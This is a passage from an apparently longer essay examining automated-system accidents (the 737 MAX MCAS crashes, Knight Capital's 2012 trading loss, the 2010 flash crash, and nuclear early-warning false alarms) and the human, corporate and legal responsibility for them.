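The Lion Air aircraft was less than three months old. After several days of faults in the speed and altitude displays, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left sensor on 28 October. The replacement was a used part refurbished by Xtra Aerospace, a Florida company, and it read 21 degrees too high. A test after installation should have exposed the error, but the engineer did not write down the readings. He gave investigators a photograph of the captain's display, supposedly taken after the repair, but the clock in it showed a time before the part had arrived.

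On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off. The nose then began to drop. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving, and the captain cut the power to the stabiliser. He carried on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still going, a decision that KNKT calls highly unusual. In the maintenance log he reported the warnings about speed, altitude and control feel, but left out the stick shaker and his use of the cut-out switches. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines that feed the instruments and released the aircraft for flight.

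Flight 610 took off at about 6.20 the next morning. The stick shaker started again, and the captain's and first officer's instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. When the pilots raised the flaps two minutes later, the stabiliser moved nose-down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. They lowered the flaps, which removed one of the conditions for MCAS to activate, and then raised them again. They could hardly have known that the flaps were connected to the stabiliser's movement, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals.

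For the next five minutes the captain countered each push with his thumb switches and held the aircraft near 5,000 feet. The first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed while air traffic controllers gave the crew one heading after another. Just before 6.31 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer pressed the switches too briefly, and within a minute the stabiliser had reached almost full nose-down.

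| Seconds before the recording ended | Movement of the stabiliser | Setting afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | Software, nose-down for 8 seconds | 3.4 (from 5.4) |
| 46 | First officer, nose-up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 39 | Software, down for 3 seconds, then first officer, up for 1 | 2.9 |
| 35 | First officer, up for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 27 | Software, down for 8 seconds, then first officer, up for 2 | 1.3 |
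| 11 | Software, down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

The force on the control column reached 103 pounds (46 kg), but the aircraft kept falling, at more than 10,000 feet a minute by the end.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered them to add instructions on the cut-out switches to the flight manual. The pilots of flight 302 used these switches after their left sensor began giving false readings shortly after take-off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) believes a bird had most likely knocked off the sensor's vane.

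According to Ethiopia's preliminary report of April 2019, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1 while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The captain trimmed it back up by only 0.3, to 2.4, and five seconds after he stopped, MCAS moved it down to 0.4. The two pilots then trimmed together and brought it back to 2.3, and the first officer called for the cut-out switches. A third command from MCAS had no effect because the motor had no power.

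The pilots now had to turn the wheel by hand. They had left the engines near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressing on the tail probably made the wheel too heavy to move. After about two and a half minutes somebody evidently switched the stabiliser's electric power back on, because the recorder shows two short nose-up inputs from the thumb switches. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser down to 1.0. The aircraft hit the ground about six minutes after take-off.

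### A few rules and a bad reading

MCAS was a tool in the strict sense. It followed a handful of rules, learned nothing, and did not switch to another way of lowering the nose once the pilots had cut its power. It was dangerous because it could move a control surface far enough to overpower the pilots, and did so without anyone's approval. Its lack of intelligence made it more dangerous, since a program with even a crude model of flight could have rejected a sensor that disagreed with its twin by 21 degrees while the aircraft was still on the runway. Random Lengths News raised this concern about systems too stupid for the critical work they do.

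Boeing needed to add only a few rules to fix MCAS. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors, acted only once each time the angle rose, and could no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots could counter by pulling the column. Boeing could have thought of these rules earlier, since the MCAS on its KC-46 tanker for the US Air Force already compared two sensors and stopped when the pilot pulled back.

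This case supports the view that speed and tight connection are dangerous. One false angle reading set off the stick shaker, corrupted the speed and altitude readings and triggered MCAS, so the pilots faced many symptoms with no obvious common cause. The case is also consistent with Carlsmith's view, because the harm was bounded and stopped once regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. But it did not stop as soon as people noticed. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and Flight 302 crashed three months later.

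### From the pilots to Boeing and the regulator

Many people first blamed the pilots and Lion Air. The airline had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. William Langewiesche, a pilot and journalist, argued in The New York Times Magazine in 2019 that better airmanship would have saved both aircraft. This view has some merit. Another crew had landed safely with the same fault. The first officer of flight 610 had struggled to fly by hand in training, and the airline's extra briefings had not fixed the problem.

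Investigators disagreed for years about the Ethiopian crew's role in the crash. The NTSB wanted the final report to name the pilots' handling of trim and thrust as a cause alongside MCAS, according to AIN (2022). Ethiopia's investigators blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The French investigation bureau, BEA (2023), accepted the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but objected to how the 
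report treated the crew's performance, especially before MCAS first activated.

Pilot error still explains less than it seems to. The Lion Air crew that survived had a third pilot with nothing else to do but watch. Both pilots of flight 610 had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours. And one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), contrasts this with the four seconds that federal guidance assumed. (AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* puts the assumption at three.)

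Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly, so it rated an MCAS failure as less than hazardous, which allowed it to rely on a single sensor. It also didn't test the full 2.5 degrees, or repeated false activations, in a simulator. The pilots were the backup for a system that Boeing had not told them about. This made them likely to become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a machine they barely controlled.

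The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report as a case against Boeing, but much of their evidence is Boeing's own correspondence. In 2013 employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". Training mattered commercially because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In 2016 an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting the system could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

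Boeing also knew from August 2017 that a warning meant to appear when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. The company decided this was not a safety problem and postponed the fix until a software update planned for 2020. KNKT thinks that if the warning had worked, the crew on the flight to Jakarta would most likely have reported the disagreement, and the checklist for it would have led the engineers to the sensor.

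It is harder to say who at Boeing knew enough to deserve the blame. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the stronger MCAS in March 2016. He told the committee he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could act repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken so long. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, but the committee could not establish that anyone had coordinated the two decisions. The company as a whole held all the relevant facts, but perhaps no single person did. That may excuse an individual engineer, but it does little to excuse the company, which was responsible for bringing those facts together.

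The FAA agreed to the request about the manual without knowing that Boeing had made MCAS stronger. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who checked the company's designs on its behalf. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the rules inadequate. If so, the people who wrote the rules share responsibility with Boeing.

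KNKT declined to assign blame and listed nine contributing factors. The last two, as the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces them, are the incomplete log entry and the crew's difficulty managing so many alerts. The FAA revoked Xtra Aerospace's repair certificate, but the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) quotes the company denying that this showed it was responsible for the accident.

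The standard precedent is the Therac-25, a Canadian machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had dropped the hardware interlocks that protected patients on earlier models and relied on software instead. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator who selected X-rays by mistake and changed to electrons within about eight seconds could leave the machine set partly for each. It then fired a beam far too strong for the patient and showed only "Malfunction 54" on the screen. When hospitals reported injuries, the company at first said the machine could not have given an overdose. Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce the error at will. Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the case and reported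 in 1993 that the older Therac-20 had the same programming mistake, but its interlocks had blown fuses and prevented overdoses.

### What the courts decided

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid more than $2.5 billion and complied with anti-fraud laws. About $1.8 billion of this was compensation for airlines, $500 million went to the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a fine. The crime was deceiving the regulator, since designing a bad system is not in itself fraud. The families later persuaded the court that honest disclosure would have led to pilot training that would have prevented both crashes, as their lawyer Paul Cassell explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026).

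Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had written to the FAA about the manual. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In January 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. The new deal cost Boeing about $1.1 billion. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) breaks this down into $444.5 million for the families, another fine of $243.6 million, and $455 million for Boeing's safety, quality and compliance work.

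O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, holding that he had no power to block the dismissal, although he thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability". He had earlier said that Boeing's offence might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026), and after Forkner's acquittal that risk was real. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

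In the civil cases over the Ethiopian crash, by contrast, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 and the families gave up their claim to punitive damages, so juries have had to decide only how much the company should pay. In the third such trial, previewed in Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*, the jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer in August 2026, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reports that the engineer's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard Boeing admit 100 per cent responsibility in open court. Because Boeing had accepted liability, no jury had to decide whether the pilots, the airline or the FAA deserved any of the blame.

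## Knight Capital's trading losses of 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in Jersey City, New Jersey, lost more than $460 million because its staff had made a mistake while installing software. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. As on the 737 MAX, a program with a few fixed rules kept doing the wrong thing while people tried to work out what was happening. But nobody died, and the company that wrote the program also ran it and bore most of the financial loss.

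The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, published the fullest account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them. At the time, the SEC barred firms that settled from publicly denying its findings. It dropped that condition in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *A Major Change in SEC Enforcement Settlements*.

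### The eighth server

Knight used a program called SMARS to send orders to stock exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might split this "parent" order into ten "child" orders of 100 shares and send them to several exchanges. It did this at high speed, without a person approving each order.

SMARS still contained an old routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Nothing switched Power Peg on for the next seven years, but the move had broken it, and once on it would keep sending orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded.

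In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. Knight's programmers marked the programme's orders with a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing the flag would have been safe if they had deleted Power Peg from every server, as they intended.

From 27 July Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so. The same flag now ran the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

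When the market opened at 9.30 on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that Knight had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have in 74 others, and would have to buy them back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Buying on this scale raises the price a firm pays, and selling lowers the price it gets, so getting out of these positions was expensive.

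### The cost of each minute

Averaged over the whole episode, the loss comes to

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million a minute

The other totals can be divided in the same way to estimate what an earlier stop would have saved.

| Time until the router stops | Trades | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,500 | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $150 million | $10 million |
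| 5 minutes | 440,000 | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Knight did not lose money at a constant rate. Large positions cost more per share to get out of than small ones, and one of Knight's attempted repairs made the fault worse partway through. Both facts suggest that Knight would have lost less than $51 million if it had stopped after five minutes, though the first minutes after the opening may have been unusually busy. Even a $51 million loss would have been almost nine-tenths smaller than the actual one.

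### Why nobody stopped it

From about 8.01 that morning, before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the routine that was about to cause the losses. But Knight hadn't designed the e-mails as alerts, staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

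When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account used partly for trades the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account. At the average rate in the table, the faulty orders would have passed that limit in less than a second. Exceeding the limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to the router.

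The main tool for watching the firm's risk also depended on people. It showed positions only after the trades had gone through, didn't display the limits and gave no automatic warning. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades had come from.

Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, since undoing an update is a common remedy when a system fails just after one. But Power Peg was still on those servers, and orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so more orders set off the fault that had begun on the eighth server.

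Norbert Wiener's warning that people may understand a fast machine too late fits the first few seconds, but it fits the rest of the 45 minutes less well, because disconnecting the router didn't require understanding Power Peg. It required someone with the authority to act on suspicion and the willingness to turn away customers unnecessarily if the suspicion was wrong. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect it.

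One of the firm's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. SMARS could have had a similar stop, or a check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, and neither needs any intelligence. As with the second sensor on the 737 MAX, the information that would have exposed the error was already in the system, but SMARS didn't use it.

### The market access rule

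The SEC penalised Knight under the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010. American brokers trade on an exchange under an identifying code, and before the rule some let customers use that code to send orders straight to the exchange with no checks ("naked access"). In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC noted that a broker is legally responsible for all trading under its code. The new rule required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders before they reach the market if they look mistaken or exceed a set financial limit. The broker must control these checks, with narrow exceptions, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

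Computers had not created the need for such checks. In its January 2010 proposal for the rule, the SEC described a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan who in 2005 meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen. He offered 610,000 shares for one yen each, and the exchange's rules didn't allow Mizuho to cancel the trade. A program that compared the order with the market price would have blocked it. Automation made such errors grow faster, and the SEC worked through an example of a program that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20:

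1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

A broker could send that to the market if it took two minutes to notice. Knight's regulator had published a close description of such an accident more than two years earlier, so Knight can't easily claim that nobody foresaw it.

Knight also had its own warning in October 2011. One of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed how that desk's system worked but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too. The SEC concluded that the firm tended to prevent only the exact problem it had just had.

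In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, accept a censure and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first that the SEC brought under the rule, according to the agency's announcement (2013). The SEC called the violations "willful", which under securities law means that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew that it was breaking a rule. The SEC did not find that anyone at Knight intended the trades or the losses.

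The standard is close to negligence, since a broker breaks the rule if its controls are not "reasonably designed", except that nobody has to suffer a loss first. According to the SEC, Knight had been breaking the rule since July 2011, more than a year before Power Peg sent an order. The SEC took action only after the accident, when the missing controls were much easier to see. Even without hindsight, it is clear that a program with access to billions of dollars needs a way to stop. The old code itself may have looked harmless on 31 July, and many firms have old code on their servers.

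### Who paid

Knight built and ran SMARS itself, so it could not blame an outside maker. After the 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, the maker and the airlines could blame each other. Even if Knight had bought SMARS, the market access rule would have made it hard to shift the blame to the vendor. In *Market Access*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, criticises firms for relying on vendors' controls without understanding how they work. A broker that buys a faulty router might sue the seller, but it still answers to the SEC for the orders the router sends.

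The order names no individual as a wrongdoer. The technician who missed the eighth server made the most obvious mistake, but a second person could have caught it in a few minutes. Other employees had left Power Peg in place, moved its counter and reused its flag. The managers have a weaker excuse than any of them, because it was their job to decide whether someone should check this kind of work. The chief executive had signed the yearly certificate, but because of a drafting error it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule. The SEC accepted that he hadn't noticed the error and had believed he was certifying compliance.

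The $12 million penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). A group of firms bailed Knight out, and the following year it merged with one of them, its rival Getco. Much of the cost therefore fell on shareholders, few of whom could have known that Power Peg existed. Knight's orders that morning also gave some other traders worse prices and others better ones. The penalty went to the US Treasury, so it compensated none of those who lost money.

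### Speed, authority and the flash crash

Knight's accident is good evidence that a program without any intelligence can ruin a firm if it acts quickly and nobody has to approve what it does. A clerk who made the same mistake once a second, day and night, would need 46 days to make 4 million trades, and a colleague would surely notice before then. The accident also fits Charles Perrow's idea of tight coupling, because each order became a trade almost at once, leaving no time to correct it. But the speed was ruinous only because Knight let SMARS commit billions of dollars. A working limit of $2 million would have kept the loss small, even with the same fault at the same speed.

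The case gives at least as much support to the view that people and institutions matter most. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, and one had automatic shutdowns, but the SMARS team had neither. These groups shared an owner and worked in the same markets, so the difference in their safeguards probably explains much of what happened.

The harm was also limited. SMARS had no goals and didn't resist when people finally stopped it. Knight bore most of the loss, and the market kept operating. Carlsmith would expect this of a tool, though a stockbroker's router is a very weak test of his view.

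In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, by contrast, the trouble spread from one firm's order to much of the American market. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, explain in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that the company's program aimed to account for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even when collapsing prices were the cause of that trading. The contracts fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, until the exchange's computers paused trading in them for five seconds. Their price then steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, but by 3.08 most were back at normal prices. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010),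 in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, didn't cause the crash but made it worse. They often took the last contracts on offer at a given price just before it moved. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty in the United States to manipulating the same futures market, and prosecutors alleged that he had contributed to the crash.

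## Nuclear weapons and their warning systems

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, whereas Knight's staff could disconnect their router and most share prices recovered within the hour after the flash crash. The missile's warhead has no intelligence or goals, yet a war fought with such warheads could kill billions. Leaders would have minutes to decide whether to start that war, using information from automated warning systems that have been wrong before.

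### Warheads, soot and famine

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were available for use, 4,012 of them deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. SIPRI's national totals are about 5,420 for Russia, 5,042 for the United States and 620 for China, according to the Ukrainian news report *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (LB.ua, 2026). The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

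Soot from burning cities could kill more people than the explosions. If it rises into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it can block sunlight for years. In 2022 a team led by Rutgers University modeled how several possible nuclear wars would affect the climate, crops and fisheries.

| War | Warheads used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
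|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In these models, famine kills between nine and fifteen times as many people as the bombs. In the larger India-Pakistan war scenario, China loses more than 80 per cent of its food calories even though no bombs fall on it.

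The last column depends on several assumptions, so it isn't a forecast. The team assumed that trade in food stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, that farmers don't switch to hardier crops, and that each country feeds as many of its people as it can and gives the rest nothing. But the team left out radioactive fallout, shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and damage to the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) links ozone damage from even the smallest of these wars to thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia.

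The largest war scenario may be too large, since its 4,400 warheads exceed the roughly 3,570 that Russia and the United States have deployed between them. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, a National Academies committee of scientists suggested 2,000 warheads for a major war and thought it more likely that a country would use about half its arsenal than all of it. But in the Rutgers model, even 250 warheads of 50 kilotons each are enough to leave 1.4 billion people without food.

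The main scientific dispute is about how high the soot would rise. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the smaller war between India and Pakistan. Their simulated fires produced nearly as much soot, 3.7 million tonnes, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon washes it out. When they started their climate model with 5 million tonnes at 9 to 13 kilometres, they got about the same cooling as earlier studies. So the two groups largely agree about what soot in the upper atmosphere would do to the climate, but disagree about how much of it the fires would lift that high.

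*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains that the groups expect different kinds of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge and draw in the surrounding air, and the rising column can carry smoke very high. Alan Robock of Rutgers objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, and had left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses in the smoke. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos scientists agreed that their simulation hadn't produced a firestorm, but argued that the concrete cities of India and Pakistan were unlikely to produce one. They also agreed that the missing heat needed more research.

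Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps, of the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2022 that much of a firestorm plume's lift comes from the heat released by condensing moisture. Dry simulations leave out this heat, so they concluded that nobody should use them to study these plumes. If firestorms form in reasonably humid air, the soot probably does reach the stratosphere. Nobody knows whether a concrete city would burn that way, and researchers are still measuring how much there is to burn. *COMBUST* (2025), for instance, maps the burnable material in American buildings, but cities elsewhere, such as Karachi, may differ.

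Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. This is a good reason to examine the laboratories' assumptions, but not evidence that those assumptions are wrong. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. The deaths in the table's fourth column don't depend on the soot.

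### The false alarms

By the late 1970s, American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Missiles from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records with commentary.

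On the morning of 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack. Headings on the National Security Archive's website give the number of missiles as 1,400. The same display appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without him on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and campaign group, recounts that after six minutes satellites had not confirmed any launch, and leaders decided against retaliation.

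Staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The National Security Archive calls the usual story, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion.

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines and, eighteen seconds later, 200. NORAD's computer regularly sent messages giving the number of incoming missiles, normally 000, and a failed 46-cent chip had apparently replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. But the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and within about three minutes NORAD's duty officers judged the warning false. NORAD then ran the computers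 for three days to find the fault, and the error recurred on 6 June. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, records that some crews started their engines again.

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but that month's alarm came at mid-morning in Washington, so the story fits the June 1980 alarm better.

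The Soviet Union had its own false alarm just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. After about five minutes, Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

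Petrov's judgement mattered, but The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) probably goes too far in crediting him with stopping a retaliatory launch. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack. The timing made a mistake more likely, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. A secret American review later concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" that year.

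All three warnings were false, and in the American cases correct information was available from the satellites and radars throughout. People at NORAD compared one source with another, which the software on the 737 MAX and at Knight did not do, and they stood the forces down. Defense Secretary Harold Brown relied on this human checking when he assured Carter, as quoted in Time, that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken based on ambiguous computer information".

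Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, treats the false alarms as normal accidents in Charles Perrow's sense, and argues that officials blamed a chip or a tape to avoid questioning the system. If a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. Soviet officers might then have seen the American alert on their own screens and reacted to it. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, a US defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

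The number of alarms also matters. The senators in Hart and Goldwater, in *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, investigated the June 1980 alarms. They counted 147 occasions in eighteen months when staff held a conference to assess a possible threat, or about 98 a year. Suppose officers wrongly believe one such alarm in 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. Over fifty years, the chance that they do so at least once is

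1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁴⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

Most of those alarms were easy to dismiss, so the true risk per alarm may have been far lower. The risk would have been higher during a crisis, when people might have reacted less calmly.

### Perimeter and the pledges of human control

The Soviet Union designed Perimeter, sometimes called the Dead Hand, because its leaders feared that an American first strike on Moscow would kill everyone entitled to order retaliation. The National Security Archive describes it as a semi-automatic system that could act under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers deep in a bunker could then fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos. The American journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

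Perimeter's designers argued that a leader who trusts the country to retaliate after his death has less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. But the argument depends on the sensors and on a handful of officers who would have almost no other information. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied the Soviet system, was uneasy about leaving so much to those officers and to automation.

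Western writers usually say that Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty, and former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it during a public quarrel with Donald Trump in July 2025. Neither remark shows what the system can do now.

In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month Congress wrote into law a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Russia has made no comparable public pledge.

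As of 2026, no treaty backs these promises, and there is no agreed way to check them. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command in 2025, but such resolutions don't bind governments. Governments keep these systems so secret that outsiders can do little more than make assumptions about them. Kristensen and Korda assume that nuclear forces use AI mainly for support jobs, such as predicting maintenance and running training simulators.

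Biden and Xi's statement calls for human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would still be met if a president had only five minutes to decide, a computer's summary of an attack and no independent way to check that summary. The American pledge of 2022 is better because it also covers the information the president acts on.

### Waiting for someone to decide

There is some force to the objection that nuclear weapons show only how dangerous people are, since a warhead in its silo does nothing. In all three alarms, people declined to act on what their screens showed, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Anyone who thinks capability alone makes a machine dangerous has to explain those eighty years of restraint. Part of the explanation is that only nine governments have the weapons, unlike in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, and that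 each of them has reason to fear retaliation.

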